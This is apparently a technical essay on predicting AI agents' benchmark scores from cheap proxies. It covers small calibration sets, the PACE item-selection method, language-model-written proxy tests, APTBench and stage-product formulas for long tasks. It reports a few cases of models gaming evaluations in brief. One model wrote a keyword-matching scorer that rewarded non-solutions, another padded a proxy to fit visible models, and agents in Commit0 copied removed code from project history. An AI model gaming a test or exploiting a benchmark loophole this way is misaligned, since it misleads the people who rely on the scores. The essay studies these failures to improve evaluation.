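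Regression on selected questions is safer with more calibration models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reports good results from this approach with 30 to 50 calibration models, but its selection method struggled when there were very few. With six or eight models, the data can support little more than a straight line fitted to one proxy chosen in advance.

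### Models from the same family

Models from one developer often share training data, design and training methods, so their scores aren't always independent evidence. If one does better on SWE-bench than predicted from its proxy score, the others probably will too. In an extreme case, four models from one family might score about 30 on the proxy and 25 on the target, and four from another about 80 and 65. The correlation across all eight would be close to 1 even if the proxy couldn't rank the models within either family, because a line can always be drawn through two clusters.

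A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates the loss. If models come in groups of *m* and the errors within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of models is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to five models that voted on how to classify software. Their votes had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were worth only about 1.6 independent voters. By the same formula, twelve models in four families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between siblings' errors, are worth about six independent models. With six models instead of twelve, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.95 would widen from 0.83–0.99 to about 0.60–0.99.

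Researchers can check for the problem by calculating the correlation within each family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) does this and adds a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the scores within each family and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation as strong as the real one. Shuffling this way doesn't change the differences between families, so they can't produce a significant result by themselves. The test needs several models per family, since the scores in a family with only one model can't be shuffled.

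The safest design is to hold out one whole model family at a time. *Sloth* (2024), a method for predicting benchmark scores across model families, reports its test errors separately for each family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* also removes the test models' families from the fitting data in one of its comparisons.

Developers' names may be a poor guide to which models are related. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models by the same provider, predictions didn't get clearly worse by their strict standard, although one of the two tests came close. Predictions did get worse when they removed models with very similar score profiles, regardless of provider. They had 84 models, so close substitutes usually remained after they removed a provider, but a study with eight models wouldn't have those substitutes. They also kept only one setting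 of each model, because a near-duplicate would have made prediction trivially easy. For the same reason, a calibration set shouldn't count the same model at three reasoning levels as three models.

### When all the models score alike

A proxy can have a small prediction error but a weak correlation with the target scores. In the six-model example, the scatter around the line is 2.4 points and the target scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, so the correlation is 0.99. If the target scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points and the scatter stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.61, even though the prediction errors would be no larger.

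On SWE-bench Verified, Song and colleagues' predictions had the smallest leave-one-out error of their four target benchmarks, 2.09 points, but also the lowest Pearson correlation, 0.61. The lasso predictions had a correlation of only 0.16, yet their error was just 2.82 points. An error below 3 points is therefore weak evidence of predictive skill on this set of models.

A wide range of model ability, by contrast, raises the correlation. Adding two or three very weak models to a set of strong ones can push it above 0.9, because almost any test separates the weak models from the strong ones. The proxy may still be useless for choosing between the strong models. Researchers should therefore report the correlation for the range in which people will use the proxy, as well as for the full set.

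A useless predictor can also have a correlation below 0 when the correlation is calculated from leave-one-out predictions. In the six-model example, guessing the average of the other five gives 50.2 for the weakest model and 40.6 for the strongest, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest. The guesses fall as the real scores rise, and their correlation is exactly −1. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the same bias in classification and finds that it also affects more sophisticated methods. Comparing a predictor's errors with those of the guess-the-average baseline is easier to interpret than the correlation.

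### What to publish

A report on a proxy should let readers repeat the fit and judge how much the selection of models and proxies helped it. It should contain:

- the proxy and target scores of every model tested, with exact versions, scaffold, budget, reasoning settings and number of runs
- the number of models and families, and the reason for leaving any model out
- the number of proxies, scoring rules and curves tried, including those that failed
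- the correlation with its interval, and the range and standard deviation of the target scores
- the held-out error, what was held out (single models, families or later releases), and which choices the researchers repeated in each round
- the error from always guessing the average of the other models
- the fitted formula, and a prediction interval for a new model
- the share of held-out scores that fell inside their intervals.

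The last item is informative only with many held-out models. If intervals labelled 95% really covered only 80% of new scores, the scores of all six models in a test would still fall inside their intervals about a quarter of the time.

Beating the average is also an easy test when a model already has public benchmark scores. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a harder baseline. It predicts the task results of each of six models from the other five, using an existing benchmark score and three simple features of the task, such as the number of actions required. This baseline explained 15.2% of the variation in the held-out results. Adding scores from a separate set of short tests raised the figure to 15.4%, and adding measures from the agents' own runs lowered it to 8.3%. Six models are too few to rule out a useful gain from the short tests, but a new proxy should be compared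 with the same kind of baseline, because existing data may already provide the information it adds.

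## Selecting predictive items from existing tests

PACE, a method by Song and colleagues, searches 44,238 items from 19 existing tests for the 100 that best predict scores on an agent benchmark, using the scores of only 14 models. Picking the best of even ten proxies can make it look more predictive than it is, and PACE picks from far more candidates.

### How PACE picks 100 items

PACE starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Filling in the table requires running all 19 tests, and one run costs about $890 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, more than a run of SWE-bench Verified. Once PACE has selected 100 items, a new model has to answer only those, which costs a little over a dollar.

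Each round of the leave-one-out test sets one model aside and selects items using the other 13. PACE first calculates each item's relevance, which is the Spearman correlation between the models' scores on the item and their target scores. This invented example has six models and four pass-or-fail items.

| Model | Target score | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
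| B | 74 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C | 73 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D | 70 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| E | 68 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| F | 65 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.88 | −0.88 | 0.29 | None |

PACE ignores the sign of the correlation, so items 1 and 2 count as equally relevant, even though only the weaker agents pass item 2. Item 4 is useless because every model passes it.

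With so many items, some will look highly relevant by chance. Suppose six of the 13 models pass an item for reasons unrelated to the target. The chance that they are exactly the six best agents, or exactly the six worst, is 2 in 1,716. In a pool of 44,238 such items, about 52 would separate the models perfectly. Real items are less random than this, since strong models tend to pass more of them, but selecting items by relevance alone is still risky.

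PACE's second measure, leverage, doesn't depend on the target. It comes from singular value decomposition, a way of approximating a large table with a few patterns. In each pattern, every model has a position and every item has a weight, and their product is the pattern's contribution to that model's score on that item. One pattern might separate strong models from weak ones, and another might separate models good with images from those good with long documents.

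An item's leverage is the sum of its squared weights. For example, an item with weights of 0.03 and 0.04 on two patterns has a leverage of 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025. Each pattern's squared weights add up to 1 across the pool, so with two patterns and 44,238 items, the average leverage would be 2/44,238, or about 0.00005. An item with high leverage closely follows the main differences between models, so its result is less likely to be a fluke.

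PACE fills some of the 100 places with the most relevant items, and the rest with the items that have the highest relevance multiplied by leverage. For each list, it converts a model's results into positions on a few patterns, then uses linear regression to predict the target score from those positions. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two predictions. If the predictions are 73% and 70%, and the first has a weight of 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 70, or 71.8%.

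It is unclear whether the experiments with the second list used a new model's scores on the whole pool or only on the selected items. The formula uses the whole pool, but Song and colleagues also state that a new model needs to answer only the selected items. If the experiments used the whole pool, the reported accuracy would be that of a test costing $890.

Finally, PACE corrects for noise in the target scores. It draws tasks at random from the target benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every model's score from the draw. It does this 300 times and fits the regression to all 300 sets of scores at once. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the error from 2.75 to 2.09 points and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.39 to 0.67.

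Gains of that size are surprising. Fitting a least-squares regression to 300 versions of a score gives the same result as fitting it to their average, and here the average should be within about 0.1 points of the original score. The resampling may have helped indirectly, because a fixed penalty on large regression weights has less effect when the data is repeated 300 times. If so, a smaller penalty would have helped just as much.

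### Results on four targets

The target scores came from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold. The table shows the leave-one-out results with 100 items. SWE-bench Multimodal resembles SWE-bench, but its issues include images such as screenshots.

| Target | Mean absolute error (points) | Spearman | Pearson | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 83.3% |
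| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90.1% |
| Average of the four | 3.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 84.4% |

The paper's headline figures, which are averages over four targets, look better than its ranking of models on SWE-bench Verified. The Pearson correlation there is 0.61 across 14 models, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

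The number of items made little difference. Averaged over the four targets, 25 items gave an error of 4.02 points and a Spearman correlation of 0.83, while 400 items gave 3.30 points and 0.87. This is probably because the items measure a broad difference between models, which takes few questions to detect.

### A small error with almost no ranking

Song and colleagues compared PACE with the lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods that penalise large weights. These are the results for SWE-bench Verified.

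| Method | Error on known models | Error on held-out models | Spearman, held out | Pearson, held out | Pairs ordered correctly, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 1.34 | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 78.5% |
| Lasso | 0.00 | 2.82 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72.0% |
| Ridge | 0.19 | 2.71 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 70.9% |

The lasso ranks the models poorly, but its held-out error is small because scores on this target span a narrow range. That error is below PACE's average of 3.80 points across four targets. Ridge ranks the models about as well as PACE, so PACE's clearest advantage here is its smaller error.

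A rough estimate from the published figures is that PACE's error is about a quarter lower than the error from guessing the average score of the other 13 models. If PACE's errors are roughly normal and its predictions have no systematic bias, its error of 2.09 points and Pearson correlation of 0.61 imply that the target scores have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Guessing the average would then be off by about 2.8 points, which is almost exactly the lasso's error.

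Other evidence suggests a narrow range of scores. OpenHands noted only a small gap on SWE-bench between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists scores for eight of the 14 models under a different, minimal scaffold, all between 70.8% and 76.8%. Predicting each of these scores as the average of the other seven would give an error of 2.1 points. The remaining six models probably include weaker ones, which would increase the error for the full set.

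PACE looks better across all four targets. With the strongest penalty tried, the lasso had an average error of 7.49 points and a rank correlation of zero, much like a constant guess. PACE's average error was 3.80 points, about half as large.

The share of correctly ordered pairs also needs a higher baseline than the 50% that Song and colleagues use. Each pair consists of the held-out model and one of the 13 known models, whose true order the method has already learned. Guessing that the held-out model ranks in the middle would order 73% of pairs correctly on average. This would explain how the lasso gets 72.0% of pairs right with almost no rank correlation. PACE's 78.5% on SWE-bench Verified is about 5 points above this baseline, and its four-target average is about 11 points above.

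### How independent the check was

PACE selects its items again in each round, which avoids the worst form of overfitting. Song and colleagues used "held-out validation" to tune its settings, including the penalty, the split of the 100 places and the weight of each list, but they don't describe a separate inner round for this tuning. They may therefore have tuned the settings on the same 14 models they used to measure the error, which would make the reported error too low.

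For the lasso and ridge, Song and colleagues chose the penalty on the same rounds that they scored, to give the two methods their best chance. Picking the best penalty for each target, instead of one penalty for all four, only lowered the lasso's average error from 5.83 to 5.69 points and ridge's from 5.18 to 5.16. PACE has more settings to tune, so it could have gained more from this.

Eleven of the 14 calibration models also share a family with at least one other model in the set (for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5). When PACE predicts the score of one of these 11, its calibration data usually include a related model. Holding out whole families would show how much this improves the predictions.

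### Picture puzzles as a test of programming

Oddly, 65 of the 100 items that PACE chose for SWE-bench Verified come from tests that involve images, although the benchmark consists of text and code. VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from screenshots, supplied 34 of them, and VisualPuzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems, supplied 29. The other two came from MMMU, a set of questions with images from many academic subjects. Only seven of the 100 items test code generation, and the counts by skill imply that none came from HumanEval or MBPP, two standard tests of writing short functions.

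Song and colleagues explain that most of the calibration models can already handle basic code editing, so items that test it no longer separate them, while the image items still separate the strongest models. This is a reasonable explanation of why the method chose the image items, but it doesn't show that repairing software requires visual skill. Models from well-funded developers may be good at both images and programming because those developers invest in both. The image items would then identify strong models without measuring any skill the agent uses to repair software.

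The selections for the other targets favour this second reading.

| Target | VisualWebBench items | VisualPuzzles items | PlanBench items (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 6 | 14 | 37 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34 | 29 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| SWT-Bench | 34 | 5 | 56 |

SWE-bench Multimodal received only 25 items from the image tests, including nine from MMMU, even though its issues contain images. Song and colleagues suggest that agents can solve many of its tasks from the text and code alone. Even so, if the selection revealed which skills a target requires, the text-only benchmark should not have received far more image items than this one.

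The explanation may be even simpler, because some of the calibration models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. If they failed the image items for that reason, the items would partly measure whether a model can process images, and the prediction for a new text-only model that programs well would be too low.

Removing the image tests from the pool and repeating the whole procedure would help settle the question. If the error stayed near 2.09 points, other items could predict the scores about as well. Song and colleagues caution that the weights of individual items are unreliable with only 14 models. Readers should be equally cautious about their claim that the selected items show which skills each benchmark requires.

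Selecting items to match the target scores also reproduces any fault in those scores. The OpenHands Index includes a fifth benchmark, Commit0, which PACE doesn't use. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that the benchmark's makers have removed from a project. Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that agents could find the original code in the project's history. After OpenHands removed the history, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, while several other models lost about 12 points. Items selected to match the old scores would have rewarded whatever distinguished the models that copied the original code.

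### Letting a language model write the proxy

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, had language models write new proxy tests instead of selecting old items. Each test-writing model had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program to score the answers. It received the target scores of seven "visible" models and records of their runs, and could try its tasks on those models and revise them any number of times. Three other models stayed hidden until the end, when the researchers collected new answers from all ten.

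The table gives the results for SWE-bench Verified, based on the new answers.

| Model that wrote the proxy | Pairs of visible models ordered correctly | Pairs with a held-out model ordered correctly | Spearman, all ten | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | 0.29 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | 0.59 | 22.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 59% | 0.19 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | 0.14 | 3.0 |
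| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | −0.19 | 18.7 |

The five proxies ordered between 40% and 62% of all pairs correctly. A random ordering of ten models would get 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so none of these results clearly beats chance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the best proxy reached 69%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy had the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified but ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The lasso also had small error and ranked models poorly.

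The run records show how the overfitting happened. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks whose results matched the visible models' target scores. The rules required at least 40 tasks, so it added 31 on which all the visible models scored the same. This test ordered 90% of pairs of visible models correctly, as did a later version with 50 tasks. With new answers from the same models, the 50-task version's figure fell to 55%. Claude Opus 4.7's proxy fell from 80% to 50%.

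GPT-5.4 wrote a scoring program that checked answers for keywords, signs of code and suitable length. The program gave high scores even to non-solutions that the researchers made from the expected keywords, an empty function and padding. In the same run, Kimi K2.6, one of the three models meant to be held out, had also been answering under the name of the visible model Kimi K2.5, so it was not held out.

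Zhu and colleagues report one selected run for each combination of writer and target, so the ranking of the writers means little. The drop from saved to new answers is more informative because it appears even among the models used to build the proxy. Anyone who repeatedly revises a proxy against a few models should therefore test it on new answers from those models, as well as on new models, before trusting the fit.

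### Turning agent records into questions

Another way to make a short test is to split up the records of successful agents. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) does this for base models, which have finished their main training on text but not the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. Base models can't yet work as agents, so developers can't use agent benchmarks to predict which ones will become good agents.

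APTBench's software-engineering part has 3,727 questions. In one type, the model reads the issue and the first steps of an agent's successful repair, then chooses the best plan for the next step. The correct answer is what the agent did next, and the wrong answers are steps it took later. For example, changing a particular function might be wrong because it is too early, and the right step is to rerun a script to see whether a fault is gone. Other questions ask the model to write the next command, find the faulty lines or pick a working patch from among failed ones. More than 1,600 questions concern installing a project's software.

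Such questions are more obviously related to programming than picture puzzles are. Qin and colleagues compared base models' scores with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their finished versions. They report a strong correlation for APTBench and weak ones for MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (short programs). Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 had SWE-bench scores that spanned 30 points.

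PACE's success with items from MMLU and similar tests is consistent with this, because PACE keeps only items on which its models score differently. A total score also includes thousands of questions that nearly every model answers correctly.

The APTBench comparison has several weaknesses. Model developers reported the SWE-bench scores themselves, mostly but not always using the same scaffold. Some APTBench questions use tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same collection as SWE-bench Verified, so a model that had memorised those repairs could do well on both tests. The correlation rose when the researchers left out questions with very long prompts. They suggest that some base models handle long text badly, but they excluded those questions after seeing the results, so the higher correlation needs checking on new models.

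The scores for individual question types show which ones separate the models:

| Question type | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an installation plan | 14% | 90% |
| Choose a fix for an installation error | 17% | 86% |
| Choose the working patch | 24% | 66% |
| Choose the next step of a repair | 27% | 61% |
| Write the next command of a repair | 0% | 30% |
| Find the faulty lines | 22% | 34% |
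| Choose a test that exposes the fault | 21% | 29% |

The questions about finding faulty lines have four options, and the models score barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Installation questions separate the models much better, although SWE-bench evaluators normally install the software before the agent starts. GLM-4.5 scored zero on them, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. A correct answer had to match the recorded command exactly, so GLM-4.5 may have failed on format. A developer comparing checkpoints should inspect such a result before including it in an average.

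### Scoring a model on someone else's successful run

A likelihood-based proxy measures how much probability a model assigns to every token in a successful agent's record, whereas multiple-choice questions score each decision only as right or wrong. The evaluator feeds the record to the model and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that came next. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln(*p*). For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.77. A lower loss means that the model gave the successful run a higher probability.

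Once the records exist, this method needs no computing environment and no new agent runs. It also gives a usable number for small models that can't solve any SWE-bench tasks, so a developer could compare many mixtures of training data on small models before training a large one.

Developers on Marin, an open project for training language models, have proposed testing this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They would measure each model's loss on a strong model's successful records, fit the relation between that loss and benchmark score, and check the fit on held-out models. They also suggest subtracting the loss on successful records from the loss on failed ones, because the difference may reflect judgement more than general fluency.

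The early evidence is mixed. In a study of mathematics problems with about 15 models from one family, neither the plain loss nor the difference between failed and successful records tracked performance well. The relations were weak or changed direction, and the difference did worse than the plain loss. This doesn't rule out a better relation for software repair, but a single family should have been a relatively easy test.

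Agent records may cause problems too. A model may assign a record a high probability because a closely related model wrote it, or a low one because it would have repaired the fault differently. The average also weights every token equally. Choosing which file to open may take only ten tokens in a record of 10,000, so a model could predict the routine text very well and still choose the wrong file.

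Scoring parts of the record separately could reduce this last problem. In April 2026, dlwh (2026), in *[evals] Add capability raw validation slices* proposed code for Marin that separates the agent's messages, tool calls, tool output and final patch, and adds tests on records labelled as successes or failures. Developers would have a reason to use the loss on tool calls and patches if it predicted SWE-bench scores better than the loss on the whole record. Testing this still requires models with known benchmark scores, including some from families left out of the fit.

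## Calculating long-task success from short stages

Multiplying an agent's success rates at the separate stages of a long task, each measured from a clean start, gives a prediction for the whole task without any calibration models. If agents do much worse in full runs than predicted, the number of stages alone can't explain their low success rate.

### The product formula

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, set out this method for coding agents. They define each stage by a condition that an evaluator can check, such as passing the integration tests, and not by a number of turns. Before each stage, the evaluator places the agent at a checkpoint, a saved state of the project in which all the earlier stages are complete. The agent keeps the same model, scaffold and tools as in a full run. If *q*₁ is its success rate at the first stage, *q*₂ at the second, and so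 on up to stage *n*, then

expected success = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If a task consists of four repairs and an agent succeeds at each 80% of the time, its expected success rate on the whole task is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An agent that fails more than half of such tasks may therefore have no special weakness at long tasks. The horizon-length formula for the running-sum test is based on this calculation, for the case where every stage has the same success rate.

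Researchers have to multiply the stage success rates within each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose half the tasks have four easy stages, which the agent always passes, and half have four hard stages, each of which it passes 60% of the time. The average stage success rate is 80%, and multiplying that rate over four stages predicts 41% success. But the agent completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, so its actual success rate is 56%.

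The method saves the most work when full success is rare. If an agent passes each of 20 stages 80% of the time, its expected success rate on the whole task is 1.2%, so 100 full runs would produce about one success and a very uncertain estimate. With roughly the same work, researchers could attempt each stage 100 times, which would narrow the estimate to between about 0.7% and 1.8%, provided the stage rates also hold in a full run.

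That condition depends on the checkpoint. An agent told at the start which file to repair no longer has to find it. Several short runs may also have a larger combined budget than one long run. An agent's own solution to the first stage may be correct but incompatible with a second checkpoint built from the human solution. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish the stages, starting states, visible history and budgets, and to calculate the prediction before seeing any full runs.

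### The horizon residual

To compare the prediction with full runs, Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success).

If the agent in the four-repair example completes 10% of its full runs, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the product predicts.

A positive residual shows that the agent does worse in full runs than its stage results predict, but not why. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, a long history may have distracted the model, or the checkpoints may have made the stages too easy by giving away information. A residual near zero means the prediction was about right, although damage from earlier work and recovery from mistakes could be cancelling out. A negative residual means the agent beat the prediction, perhaps because it went back and corrected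 its mistakes.

Researchers can find where the shortfall appears by calculating ln(*q* / *r*) for each stage, where *r* is the success rate at that stage among full runs that passed every earlier stage. These terms add up to the residual. In Peng and colleagues' illustration, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third gap is the largest, equivalent to the success rate falling from 80% to 44%. The agent may still have caused this gap during the first or second repair, by leaving a problem that only the third exposed.

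The residual is imprecise when few full runs succeed. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 full runs, a residual of 1.4 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3. About 90% of the variance comes from the full runs, so more stage tests would barely narrow the interval, while 200 full runs would narrow it to about 0.9 to 1.9. If no full run succeeds, the residual is infinite and the researchers can only report the counts.

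Dividing the task differently could even change the sign. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the sign stays the same.

### Why agents fail more often on longer tasks

Peng and colleagues separate three causes that a falling success rate can hide. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example | Way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
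| More chances to err | Ten repairs, each as hard as a single repair | Multiply the success rates of the stages |
| Harder stages | The later repairs involve poorly tested code | Compare the stages from clean checkpoints |
| Damage from earlier work | An incomplete first repair makes the second one fail | Correct the code or history and run the later stage again |

The product of the stages' success rates accounts for the greater number of chances to err in a long task. It also accounts for harder stages, because the researchers measure each stage's success rate separately. It doesn't include damage from earlier work, so that damage shows up in the residual, the gap between the predicted and actual success rates on the full task.

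A longer task can also make identical steps harder before the agent has made any mistake. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The model attempted 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested at 48 and 96 steps.

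Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao kept the number of requested results at 24 but doubled the length of the lists, the share of correct runs fell by 11.5 percentage points. When the model received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Multiplying the success rates of separately tested stages can therefore overestimate success on the full task if starting each stage fresh also shortens the input.

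These were arithmetic problems without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software. Two 2026 benchmarks for coding agents compare clean starts with continuous work on the same code.

### ChainSWE: three bugs in a row

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains. Nearly every chain has three bugs, and the repairs within a chain touch overlapping code. Seven models worked on the chains under three methods of managing context. In the clean condition, each bug started from a repository that already contained the human repairs for the earlier bugs. In the continuous condition, the agent started a new conversation for each bug, but the repository kept the agent's own earlier edits.

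The agents repaired 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct repository and 36.5% when they worked on top of their own edits. The decline appeared only after the first bug, as the results for GPT-5.5 show.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repository | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier edits | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

When agents started from a correct repository, the later bugs were no harder to fix than the earlier ones and possibly easier, so harder stages can't explain the decline. Keeping the earlier conversation made almost no difference on average (36.9% with it, 36.5% without), which suggests that most of the damage was in the code.

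When the agents worked continuously with the simplest method of managing context, they failed on a second or third bug 663 times. In 318 of these cases, the same system had repaired the bug when it started from a correct repository. Some of the 318 are probably due to chance variation between runs. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the failure to a single file, the agent had usually done too little earlier. In one project, the human repair changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the issue named, and a later test failed because of the missing changes. It may be unfair to blame the agent for some of these omissions, because an issue doesn't always mention what later tests will require.

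Jin and colleagues also report how often an agent repaired every bug in a chain, which allows a rough test of the product formula. Averaged over all models and methods, the rate was 20.0% in the clean condition and 17.0% in the continuous one. The clean attempts were separate, so 20.0% estimates the product, averaged over chains. The residual is only ln(20.0 / 17.0) ≈ 0.16.

The success rate can drop 22 points per bug but only 3 points per chain because failures cluster. A bad first repair can cause the second and third to fail too, which lowers the success rate per bug but not per chain, since the chain had already failed at the first bug. For the same reason, cubing the continuous per-bug rate (0.365³) gives about 5%, far below the 17.0% of chains that agents completed. The formula needs each stage's success rate from runs in which all the earlier stages succeeded.

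The product therefore predicted complete success fairly well on these short chains, although it would have poorly predicted the number of bugs repaired. The 3-point gap is uncertain because every combination of model and method used the same 100 chains. Complete success fell in 17 of the 21 combinations, rose in two and stayed the same in two. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which one model, Qwen3.7-Max, had repaired more than half the bugs from clean starts, and longer chains could behave differently.

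### SWE-Milestone: months of development

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests larger pieces of work. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Some milestones depend on others, and the agent receives each one only after submitting those before it. Agents scored over 80% when they attempted milestones separately, starting each from the correct version of the project. When they worked continuously on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

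Neither number is a success rate, so the gap between them may not reflect a huge horizon residual. The score gives partial credit for each milestone. Suppose a milestone requires an agent to make ten failing tests pass, and the agent fixes eight but breaks three tests that used to pass. Its recall, the share of required tests fixed, is 80%. Its precision, which measures the share of changed test results that improved, is (8 + 1) / (8 + 3 + 1), or 75%. The added ones avoid division by zero. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 77%, even though the agent hasn't completed the milestone.

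Using these scores in the product formula would give a misleading result. The projects average 14 milestones, and 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%, which would be the chance of finishing every milestone. The 38.03% is average partial credit, so comparing the two would suggest that agents do far better in continuous work, when they do much worse.

To test this properly, researchers would need to measure how often agents fully complete each milestone from a clean start. They would then multiply these rates within each project and compare the product with the share of continuous runs that complete every milestone. That share may be close to zero, because even the best agent fully completed only 13.37% of individual milestones in continuous work, so shorter sequences of three or four milestones would give more useful results. Researchers would also have to check that the agents' own solutions are compatible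 with the later checkpoints.

The benchmark still provides good evidence that continuous work causes problems. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding required features at a fairly steady rate but broke more and more existing ones. Multi-step SWE, in which agents also build on their own code, could support the same comparison if researchers added clean starts.

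### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Some researchers have applied the same reasoning to tasks that nobody has divided into stages, using human working time as a measure of length. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a set probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks and ran each agent about eight times per task. They then fitted a curve for each agent,

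success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, but they had doubled at almost the same rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate is 0.5^(*t* / *h*), where *t* is the time a human needs for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the product formula with equal stages of any size,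 so an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task as to complete six ten-minute tasks in a row.

The constant failure rate fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The fixed ratio would also explain why both horizons double at the same rate. People did not fit the pattern, completing about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones, where a constant rate would predict less than 1%.

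In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull curve, 0.5^((*t* / *h*)^*k*), in which the failure rate can change during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if *k* is higher. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The next table shows how much difference this makes.

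| Task length | Success at a constant rate (*k* = 1) | Success at *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

The gap is much wider at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds at a constant failure rate and about 3 seconds at *k* = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

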